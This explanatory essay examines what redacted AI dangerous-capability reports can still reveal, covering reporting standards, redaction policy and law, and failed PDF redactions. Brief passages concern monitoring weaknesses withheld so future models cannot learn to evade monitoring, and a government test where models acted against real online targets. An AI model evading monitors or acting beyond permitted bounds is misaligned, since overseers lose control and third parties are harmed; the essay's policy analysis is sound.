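# What Redacted Reports on Dangerous AI Capabilities Can Still Reveal

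## What is a redacted dangerous-capability report, and what could it leak?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and outside evaluators and government institutes also run them. Many of the results appear in public reports that have been redacted, meaning that parts were removed or covered before release. These reports are meant to inform the public about a danger, but some of the most informative details would also help someone cause the harm. Whether a redacted report can inform the public without giving that help depends on what it contains, why parts were removed, and what a patient reader can work out from the rest.

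### The documents and who writes them

A developer publishes a system card alongside a new model to describe its testing and risks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, treats "model card", "safety card" and "model report" as names for the same thing. The developer's own staff usually write the card, drawing on tests by several in-house teams and outside evaluators. They often write it in a hurry because it has to be ready by the model's release.

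A risk report is more of an argument, in which a developer sets out, with evidence, how much risk it thinks its models pose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its second risk report in August 2026. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. According to a blog post for computer-security readers, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it deals with four threat models, meaning accounts of who or what might cause harm and how. Two of the four had risen in severity since the first report, though neither above "low". The public version is redacted. Anthropic gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

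Evaluators also write reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its companion, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a summary of its redactions. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but cut a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. But about two weeks earlier, Anthropic removed nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though the terms let Anthropic veto the whole review.

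Red-team transcripts, the rawest material, record sessions in which testers, who may be employees or hired experts, tried to draw harmful output from a model. If they succeeded, the transcript contains that output, which makes it hard to publish whole. The other documents sometimes include extracts from these transcripts and from reasoning traces, the text a model generates while it works on a problem. Lucas Sato of METR explained in a forum comment that the redactions from METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 included some of the longer reasoning-trace extracts. He said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

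### What an evaluation contains

McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 criteria for reporting an evaluation, which also serve as a list of what someone might want to redact.

An evaluation starts from a threat model, for instance a small group of novices with a modest budget who want expert laboratory advice. The evaluators then write questions or tasks, called test items, and an answer key or scoring guide. One specimen passage in the standard describes a test of 48 multi-part questions, each with about six laboratory steps to check for errors. Human experts or another AI model grade the answers.

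The next step is elicitation, which means drawing a capability out of the model. It can involve careful prompting, access to tools such as a web browser, or fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance. Any test run before then would have understated what the model could do.

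A score means little without a comparison, so evaluators often give people the same test and report a human baseline. In another specimen passage, the novices are science undergraduates, who score 60%. A model score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a score at or above 60% is only some evidence that the model has it, and more tests are needed. This is reasonable because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work.

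Under the standard, a report should also include at least one sample question and answer, which can be heavily redacted as long as a reader can still see how complex the task is. In the paper's invented example, a label replaces the protocol steps in the sample answer and gives the number of missing steps and a rough word count. The label helps an honest reader judge how hard the question is, but it also shows every reader roughly how much was removed.

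### Information that does harm

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that could do harm or enable somebody to do it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes because they cause harm in other ways. His everyday example is a burglar who knows where the money is and when the owner will be home.

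An attention hazard is a risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm, so anyone who points to the promising ones shortens the search. Trying to conceal something can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Attention can have worse results, even when no technical detail leaks. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) cites American concern about bioterrorism as what prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme.

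### Why publish, and why hold back

The main reason to publish anything despite these risks is that a safety claim is worth little if nobody outside the company can examine it. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They also argue that good documentation protects against both too much caution and too little, and that early results give governments and others time to prepare safeguards.

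Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues for a more demanding standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outside scientists can form their own views and only have to trust the evaluator not to lie. Cotra argues that publishing this evidence would also let companies copy each other's safety methods, bring in scientists who do not profit from faster AI development, and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Cotra accepts that intellectual-property redactions make full transparency impossible.

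Published reports already contain facts that readers would otherwise not know. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts that it did not have to reveal. His praise depended on the company not silently omitting the worst facts, which a reader of the public version cannot check.

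On the other side, Shevlane and colleagues gave an early and unusually direct statement that reporting evaluations is itself hazardous. The authors, among them staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were arguing for more evaluation and more reporting, so the warning did not come from people looking for reasons to stay quiet. They identified four sorts of hazardous material:

- Results, because proof that a model can do something new and offensive might spur investment in weapons programmes or cyberattacks.
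- Test datasets, because somebody else could fine-tune a model on them.
- Elicitation techniques, because a method that draws a dangerous capability out of one model may work on a similar one.
- Trained models, where researchers have deliberately made a model dangerous in order to study it.

The hazard in a bare result is the most troublesome for anyone relying on redaction, because an editor can delete every recipe from a report and still leave a summary that reveals something is possible. The paper repeats an old remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible.

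Shevlane and colleagues also worried that once test questions are public, developers might train on them, by accident or on purpose, and a good score would no longer be evidence of safety. Another worry was that a developer that learns from a rival's results that it is falling behind might cut corners to catch up. They suggested one possible policy, in which developers would tell each other only that a model had passed certain high thresholds, and wait until deployment to share more.

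The two camps disagree less than it seems on chemical and biological weapons, because the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues already lets a developer leave out sensitive details if an independent party sees them and says so in the report. Cotra writes about a different danger, that people lose control of AI systems, and evidence of that danger is less likely to contain anything a terrorist could use. The real conflict is over competition. Cotra wants rival companies to learn enough from published reports to replicate each other's safety work, while Shevlane and colleagues feared what rivals would do with some of the same knowledge. Neither work measures which effect is larger.

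### Four things a redaction may protect

Black bars look the same whatever their purpose, but leaking the text beneath them could be anything from embarrassing to disastrous, so it matters why each passage was redacted.

Some redactions protect public safety by hiding information that would help a person do serious harm to strangers, such as little-known facts about a particular pathogen. Such a leak can't be undone, and its seriousness depends on how much it adds to what anyone can already find. Lewis and colleagues compare such a fact to a puzzle piece, which is less dangerous when more of the other pieces are unknown and most dangerous when it is the hardest piece to discover.

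Other redactions protect the security of the developer, the evaluator or the model itself. The danger of disclosing these details may pass, because engineers can fix vulnerabilities. In August, METR (2026) published an account of how attackers had probed its public systems in May and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. By then the account was a useful lesson for others, but on the day of the attack it would have shown other attackers where to try.

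The most prominent dispute of 2026 was over trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't publish everything because some information could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The cuts to METR's October assessment were made for commercial reasons. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full text, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), writing that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, but accepting that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied under the same title that day, 4 December (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy within a week and saying that the company's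 reasoning reinforced concerns that AI firms put competition ahead of public safety.

A leak of that material would most obviously hurt Anthropic and help its rivals. Readers who distrust the company will therefore see a commercial motive in withholding text that "could accelerate other AI developers", but those who believe a faster race makes AI more dangerous will see a safety reason. Outsiders cannot determine how far either explanation holds without reading the passages.

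The simplest reason to redact is to protect personal privacy. Transcripts and human-baseline studies involve testers, volunteers and sometimes users, and Bostrom lists anonymity for patients, clients and reviewers among the commonly accepted exceptions to openness. Leaking a person's name may do them lasting damage even if it doesn't help a weapon-maker or a competitor.

### The determined reader

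Most people who open a 186-page risk report will not study its black bars. The reader who matters for redaction is someone determined to learn what was withheld, who has time, some expertise, AI tools and other public sources. This reader uses only published material, whereas the people who probed METR's systems were intruders. The intruders' motives are unknown, but the episode makes it reasonable to assume that somebody wants the information evaluators hold. Close reading is also common. For example, the security blogger's analysis of Anthropic's report appeared the day after the report did.

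How much a leaked fact helps a bad actor depends on their skill. Lewis and colleagues observe that a few highly sophisticated bad actors probably know an easily discovered fact already or will rediscover it, so sharing it with them does little harm, whereas many unsophisticated ones might never have discovered it alone. A well-funded state may therefore gain little from recovering a redacted sentence, and a complete amateur may be unable to use it. Redaction for public safety matters most against the people in between, and AI tools that supply missing expertise probably enlarge that group.

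The determined reader also does not need the exact words to learn something from a redacted passage. Suppose a covered name could belong to any of a thousand employees, and the visible text rules out all but four. The name is still covered, but most of the protection is gone. The four remaining names are the candidate set, the possible contents of a gap that are consistent with everything the reader can see. A redaction can protect less and less as this set shrinks.

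A reader can learn about redacted material in five ways. The covered text may still be in the electronic file, because somebody drew a box over the words without deleting them. The size of the gap rules out any contents that would not fit. The surrounding context limits what would make sense there, and a language model may be able to rank the possibilities. Other documents may contain the missing part, or enough harmless fragments to piece it together, which lawyers call the mosaic effect. Finally, if a developer withholds results only when they are alarming, a reader can guess how a test came out from the fact that its results were withheld.

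## What do laboratories and evaluators leave out, and who decides?

The company that built a model usually decides what the public may read about its dangerous-capability tests. It can follow industry guidance and a proposed reporting standard, and in California it must also obey a law, but none of these determines whether a particular sentence should be published or redacted.

### Three audiences

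The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in 2025. The guidance covers only biological tests and reflects the early thinking of the Forum's member companies. It sorts the contents of an evaluation into three tiers by who should see them. The first is public. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors. The third is private, for those responsible for guarding against the risk, mainly the developer itself. Under the guidance, an item should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

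| Tier | Normally placed here | Placed here, but may move depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific domain; outline of methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; limitations | Models tested; sample tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis of results; outline of elicitation methods |
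| Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The Forum lists eighteen items and marks eight of them as depending on the result. More than eight do, because footnotes also allow a developer to be vague about the branch of biology or the participants' expertise if the results warrant it.

Under the guidance, a developer should normally publish the name of the tested model, but should withhold it if the test found a weakness that somebody could use to raise the risk of a biological attack significantly. Yet the guidance also favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. A developer that finds a serious weakness in a public model could therefore cite the guidance for either choice. The weakness itself stays private until the developer has patched it or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

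Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods (how they had drawn a capability out of a model), but there was too little agreement to put this in the public tier. As a compromise, a public report might give the number of hours spent on elicitation, or mention in general terms that the model had tools.

Some experts also argued for publishing more when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and the report contains less sensitive information because the evaluator looked for the capability and did not find it. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. Both approaches are reasonable, but together they give the public the most detail about the least worrying tests, and a drop in detail may itself hint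 at the result.

### A standard for telling readers more

McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard, STREAM, because they thought model reports often omitted basic facts about method. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat (three), its construction and grading (nine), elicitation (three), the model's performance (three), the baseline (five) and the interpretation of the results (five). A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Only what is in the report counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline in someone else's paper. The score measures the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for a reader to see its flaws.

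Most of the criteria cover matters that have little to do with dangerous biology, such as how many questions the test had, how well human graders agreed, how many times the evaluators ran it, and how much time staff had to interpret the results before the model's release. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and changed or dropped criteria that reviewers thought might expose something sensitive. They also drafted sample answers and found that a few sentences were often enough. A developer that leaves out the number of questions therefore can't easily justify the omission by citing public safety or the effort involved.

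STREAM and the Forum's tiers differ on threat models and elicitation. STREAM requires a public report to name at least the type of attacker, the route to misuse and the AI capability that would help. Its example text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The Forum would keep "fully specified" threat models within trusted networks. This may be mostly a difference of degree, since the example text is much less detailed than a plan of attack.

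STREAM and the Forum disagree more clearly about elicitation. STREAM requires enough detail about the techniques for outsiders to interpret the test, while the Forum would publish only broad principles or a measure of effort. A measure such as "forty hours, with tools" would help a reader judge a low score, but a specialist could not tell from it whether the evaluators had missed an obvious technique.

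STREAM addresses such conflicts through attestation, in which a public statement by an independent party lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing points. The developer must confirm in the report that it gave the party that specific information, and the party's statement must be relevant to it. A general remark that outside experts were consulted is not enough. The independent party may be a government AI institute. The developer still chooses what to withhold, and it may use attestation even for details that the standard does not flag as sensitive, if it reasonably believes that publishing them would be against the public interest.

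### What a label tells an honest reader

STREAM includes an invented sample item that shows how much a well-labelled redaction can convey. The question asks for a laboratory protocol to enhance a pathogen, with labels replacing the pathogen's name and the trait to be enhanced. In the sample answer, one label replaces four protocol steps totalling about 600 words, and another replaces three containment procedures totalling about 450 words. A note says that the question is at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty and that the technical detail it requires is typical.

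A reader can tell from this that the model had to write a long answer. The two labels account for about 1,050 words in seven parts, or roughly 150 words a part. The visible text of the question also lists four things the answer must contain, including a way to check that the procedure had worked. This is harder than picking one of four options, where a model can get some questions right by guessing. The reader would have learned none of this if the page had shown only three black bars.

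The percentile ranks the question only against others in the same test, so a middling question in an easy test would get the same figure. Readers need the human baseline to know whether the test is hard for people, and they have to trust the graders on whether the hidden steps are correct.

The labels also reveal a little. The label in the question uses only "pathogen", but the one in the answer uses "viral pathogen", which rules out every bacterium and fungus. This is harmless in an invented example, but it is an easy mistake to make when somebody writes labels one at a time and never compares them.

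Which example question a developer publishes matters as much as how the developer describes it. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to publish an example question, with details such as the name of the virus redacted, and to present it as low-risk. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only if the report states whether the example is representative of the test. A developer could satisfy both by publishing a mild question and saying so, but readers would then know much less about the severe questions.

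### How Anthropic marks its gaps

Anthropic has published more rules for its own redactions than most of this guidance contains. Its early notices were short. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It used nearly the same words in February 2026 for its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can learn from such a notice at the front of a document that text is missing, but not which of the two reasons applies to any one gap.

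Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, goes further. The company undertakes to keep redactions to a minimum, to disclose the existence of each one in the public version of a risk report, and to aim to justify each briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. It gives four grounds:

- legal obligations, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties
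- intellectual property, including training methods and trade secrets
- public safety
- the privacy of individuals

Anthropic's policy now has stricter rules for labelling redactions but looser grounds for making them. The list of grounds is explicitly incomplete, so Anthropic may redact for other reasons. The intellectual property ground also no longer requires commercial sensitivity to outweigh the benefit to the public. Instead, that balance is left for outside reviewers to comment on afterwards, under a separate part of the policy.

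Anthropic's August 2026 risk report marks omissions in several ways. For example, an appendix lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights, the files someone would need to run a stolen model. As the security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. This is a sensible compromise because readers learn that more than half of the controls have caveats, and can trust the list a little less, without a thief learning which control to try first.

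Anthropic also withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring, and gave an unusual reason. It wanted to keep the descriptions out of search indexes and training data, the text from which AI models learn. The company was worried about human readers, but it was also worried that a future model might learn from the report how to avoid being monitored. Giving trusted people a confidential copy can address both worries, as long as nobody posts it online.

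The most contested gap in the report was an incident that Anthropic redacted in full. Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The model first acknowledged a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section largely faithful but objected to the redaction of the incident, which it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. It argued that the company could have published an abstracted version.

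Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out. A more abstract account would have described, for example, the kind of behaviour and how staff discovered it, without giving the technical setting. Only people with the full text can check whether that was possible here. A model's opinion on this is weak evidence, though this model had seen records that no outside reader had. Readers of the published objection at least learn that the omission may be important, which they would not have learned from a label reading "redacted".

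### Omissions that leave no mark

A black bar shows readers that something is missing, but many of the omissions that troubled McCaslin and colleagues leave no trace on the page. For its report on the model o3, OpenAI changed a public benchmark about laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but unless the developer documents such a change well, outsiders cannot follow it and may compare the score with figures from the original version. McCaslin and colleagues make a similar point about a trial in Anthropic's Claude 4 report, which measured how much AI helped people to acquire biological weapons and plan their use. The trial is less useful to outsiders if they cannot examine how Anthropic ran it.

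A report can also leave out, without saying so, any results from the model with its safeguards switched off. With them on, the model refuses dangerous requests, so it scores badly and looks harmless. If somebody later finds a way around the safeguards, the published score will understate what the model can do.

By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised some disclosure. OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each risk category, its reasons for deploying a model and any other context that was decisive. Anthropic committed to releasing key information, "not including sensitive details". Each company decides for itself what counts as decisive or sensitive.

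### What the law allows

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents. Developers may redact them where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe each redaction's character and justification, as far as the reason for redacting permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

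Because the developer must keep the original, an investigator can later compare the justification with the text it covered. California's list of grounds for redaction is also closed, unlike Anthropic's. But the two sets of rules may not apply to the same documents. The statute's redaction rules cover what a developer publishes to comply with it. Anthropic describes its own policy as voluntary and says it handles legal requirements that differ from the policy, such as those of SB 53, in separate documents. The law's limits on redaction may therefore not apply to a risk report that goes beyond what the law requires.

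New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

The European Union separates the public's copy of a report from the regulator's. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Because a summary can leave material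 out without visible gaps, it gives a determined reader less to work with, but it also prevents ordinary readers from seeing where the full report went into more detail.

### Who holds the pen

At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. The report then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Sharing the report with staff is a real check, because an employee who thinks the public version is misleading can complain anonymously, and the company says its contracts will not stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Still, all these people work for Anthropic or help govern it.

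The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether a report is significantly redacted, so the people who approved the redactions are among those who judge whether they went too far. The Trust can also request a review at any time. It had not requested one when the August report appeared, and Mowshowitz wrote that if he were the Trust, he would do so next time at the latest.

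Reviewers under this policy see almost everything. Anthropic may withhold text from them only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive or might leak. They comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and society's, and whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement they have with the company. They may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but may otherwise publish what they like. The policy names nobody to settle disputes over what counts as confidential. In practice the terms can be stricter. For example, Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes outright.

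An evaluator with this kind of access has to decide how to write about things its readers cannot see. When METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it read a version containing five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. This is also a useful form of labelling, because it separates the claims readers could check from those they have to take on trust. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it kept its original review online next to the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, which lets readers see what METR thought of the text before the company changed it.

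An evaluator has much less control when its findings appear in a developer's document. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low and added in a single sentence of its summary that METR's external testing had produced findings "consistent with this assessment". Anthropic chose that phrase, which may be entirely accurate but could describe either strong support or a test too weak to contradict anything.

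A government institute can write the report of a test itself. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models, including Mythos 5, with their normal safeguards removed and with deliberate access to the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that the institute ran one challenge 122 times, and that in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets online. The institute reported this itself, and Anthropic had to discuss its own model's behaviour in the August report before it had reviewed the transcripts.

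## How often does hidden text stay in the file?

Even a developer that chooses its redactions carefully can publish all the text it meant to hide, because the words may remain in the file underneath the black boxes. A reader who finds them has the exact text and doesn't need to infer it.

### What the page shows and what the file stores

Timothy Lee (2011) explains in *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* that a PDF made from a word-processor document is a list of drawing instructions, such as where to put a line of text or a rectangle. Drawing a black box over a sentence only adds another instruction to the list. The box covers the sentence on the screen, but the sentence is still in the file, and a reader can often copy it into another document. A scanned page is a grid of coloured dots, so turning a patch of those dots black erases what was there.

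Files also store text that never appears on screen. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality of Adobe Acrobat Pro DC 2017* (2018) checked earlier versions of edited text, form fields and metadata (information about the document, such as its author's name). The centre also covered sensitive text with a picture and made a PDF in five different ways, and the covered text remained in the files.

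### Counting the failures

The US federal courts publish their records through an online system called PACER, and their rules require parties to redact certain details from their filings. Lee used software to search 1.8 million documents from RECAP, an archive of copies of these records that he had helped to launch. The software found redaction boxes in about 2,000 documents and flagged a few hundred where a box seemed to have text beneath it. Lee checked those by hand and confirmed 194 failed redactions.

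About 130 of the failures came from commercial lawsuits, where companies had tried to hide trade secrets such as sales figures. Others exposed medical information, addresses, dates of birth, and the names of witnesses, jurors and one child. The companies made this mistake even though they had money at stake, so a strong motive to keep a secret offers little protection against it.

Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, later searched about 10 million documents in the same archive. They found 710 with text left under the boxes, about 140,000 words in all, including 6,541 names. They gave the courts a list, and the courts notified the people affected.

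Lee found failed redactions in about one of every 9,000 documents in the archive, and Bland and colleagues found them in about one of every 14,000. The two studies used different software and probably searched many of the same files, so the difference doesn't show that lawyers had improved at redacting.

The share of redacted documents that fail is a more useful figure for anyone about to publish a redacted report. In Lee's sample, nearly one in ten of the documents with boxes failed. The share falls to about 3.5% if we include the roughly 3,500 documents in which the text had been replaced with rows of Xs. But the true rate could also be higher than one in ten. When Bland and colleagues tried Lee's method of finding redactions on a sample of court pages, nearly everything it flagged was some other black rectangle, so many of his 2,000 documents may not have been redacted. His software also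 couldn't detect failures in scanned documents.

PACER reportedly held about 500 million documents, and scaling up Lee's result would give some 54,000 redaction failures. His sample was not random, so he said only that there were thousands, and probably tens of thousands. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Analysis of Redaction Failures* (2011), called Lee's study the first analysis of such failures he had seen, though the failures were so common that he had stopped blogging about them years before.

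Hidden text appears to be much less common outside the courts. Bland and colleagues found none under the boxes in three other collections: documents released under the US Freedom of Information Act, reports by federal inspectors general, and historical national security papers. About 1,500 of the roughly 23,000 documents in these collections had redactions. The researchers had expected this result because they had heard that redaction procedures there were much more robust. Organisations that routinely release redacted documents seem to redact far better than lawyers who do it occasionally.

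The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that gathers court records, says on its page *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector* that it built a detector called X-Ray and ran it on millions of PDFs, but it doesn't say there how many failed redactions it found. On another page, *What is X-Ray and what are "bad redactions"?*, it says it sees the problem "almost every day". That suggests the failures have continued, but it isn't enough to calculate a rate. X-Ray detects only rectangles on top of text, which the project considers the most common kind of bad redaction.

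Sometimes hidden text stays in the file because the redaction software fails to remove it. Bland and colleagues tested 11 popular redaction tools, chosen from the first five pages of Google results because an ordinary user would find them there. Two of the tools drew a black box but left all the text underneath. Their developers have since fixed both. The other tools removed the text, but the gap left behind can still reveal something about it.

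### Four failures and how people noticed them

The failure most relevant to dangerous-capability reports involved the manual for screening passengers at US airports. In 2008 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wanted a redacted copy to show to companies bidding for screening work. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Breach of Sensitive Security Information* (2010), specialists met to agree on which passages to cover, and one of them then made the file. The TSA's written instructions required staff to create two redacted versions that looked identical and had the same name, although only one was secure. In March 2009 the TSA posted a version with the text still in the file under the redaction boxes, as part of a contract for seven airports in Montana.

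Staff had already missed one chance to catch the mistake in August 2008, when a colleague wrote that the page headers still carried a security marking. A week after publication, somebody noticed the same markings online. A senior official in the redaction office said no harm had been done, and the office covered the headers and sent back a new copy, which still had the text under the boxes. The offices that published the file never tested it because they assumed the redaction office had.

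The manual stayed online until December, when a TSA employee warned several offices. The agency's blog team received an email about it the next day. According to AVweb's *TSA Screening Manual Posted Online*, the 93 pages covered hand searches, the limitations of screening equipment, the handling of officials and samples of federal identity documents. That version was already out of date, and the TSA could respond by reviewing and strengthening its procedures. A laboratory that leaked a method for making a pathogen more dangerous could not remedy the leak that way.

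In 2011 the UK's Ministry of Defence made a similar mistake with a report on reactor safety in its future nuclear submarines. Anti-nuclear campaigners had obtained the report's release, and Parliament published it on its website in February with the covered text still in the file. Channel 4 News reported that the hidden passages included expert opinion on whether the fleet could withstand a catastrophic accident, and measures the US Navy used to protect its own submarines. The press noticed the mistake in April. The ministry said it had replaced the file as soon as it was told of the problem, but Google had already automatically made a searchable copy that displayed everything, and the website Cryptome still hosted the full text.

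The Register's *Redaction FAIL* (2011) argued that the newspapers had exaggerated the harm. The report's original classification was only one step above unclassified, and its account of American reactor design was very general. Recovering a secret does not necessarily make it possible to do damage with it. Still, the error was avoidable, because the National Archives had warned in 2006 that people often poorly understood how electronic formats store information. The Daily Telegraph then checked other government websites and claimed to have found four similar failures from three departments, as Journalism.co.uk reported in *Secrets revealed after newspaper uncovers technical errors in MoD data*.

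Somebody noticed the hidden text much sooner in January 2019, when lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, filed a response to prosecutors who said he had lied to them. Jon Swaine, a Guardian reporter, found that he could copy the text from under the black bars. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Thank you to everyone who can't redact documents properly* (2019), the filing contained little of substance apart from what he uncovered.

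The press misreported the most recent of these cases more than any other. On 19 December 2025 the US Justice Department released 4,085 PDFs about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as a new law required. Online readers soon found that they could copy text from under black boxes, including allegations about payments to witnesses and threats to victims. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* confirmed that this worked on a government exhibit and treated it as one of several errors in a hurried release.

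Peter Wyatt's *A case study in PDF forensics* (2025), written for the PDF Association, an industry body, found that such reports had confused two sets of files. Wyatt examined a small random sample of the new release and found that the department had blacked out the page images, leaving nothing underneath. In the news stories he checked, the recoverable text came from court exhibits that the department had published earlier, one of them from a lawsuit against JPMorgan Chase. His sample can't rule out a badly redacted file elsewhere in the release, and he looked only briefly at the 10,593 further PDFs that followed. He also found that the department's files still contained hidden details of the software it had used.

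### What proper removal achieves

The safest method is to remove the words before making the PDF. According to Lee, the US National Security Agency recommends deleting the sensitive text from the original word-processor document, putting filler in its place, and only then converting the document. There is no text to recover because the PDF never contained it. Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure way to redact. A label like the ones in the sample question from McCaslin and colleagues can serve as the filler, as long as the author replaces the words with it rather than laying it over them.

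Often the person redacting a report has only the finished PDF and must rely on a redaction tool. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tested one such tool, Adobe Acrobat, and counted a redaction as successful only if the data was gone from every part of the file. The centre recovered nothing from documents created with Adobe's own software or Microsoft Word, and the redactions also removed earlier versions of the text. But documents created with CutePDF and LibreOffice still held remnants in their font data, and in one test these revealed an entire password. Acrobat's separate function for removing hidden information did not clear them either.

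The same tool, used correctly, can therefore succeed on one file and fail on another that looks identical. The centre advised organisations to check which program had created a document before redacting it, and to treat the file as unsafe if that information was missing. Its test covered a 2017 version of Acrobat. The PDF Association's conference talk *High-Security PDF Redactions* (2020) reported that Adobe had since published extra steps to close the known leaks, but that few other products had implemented them all. It also warned that people might find more flaws.

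The talk proposed turning each redacted page into a picture, then using software to recognize the visible words so that people can still search the text. The Justice Department seems to have done much the same with the Epstein files. Without the second step, readers can't search or copy the parts they are allowed to see, which is why Lee advised against printing a document, marking it with a pen and scanning it. The DHS inspector general also noted that the TSA's locked files did not appear to meet the department's accessibility rules, because software that helps disabled people could not read the visible text.

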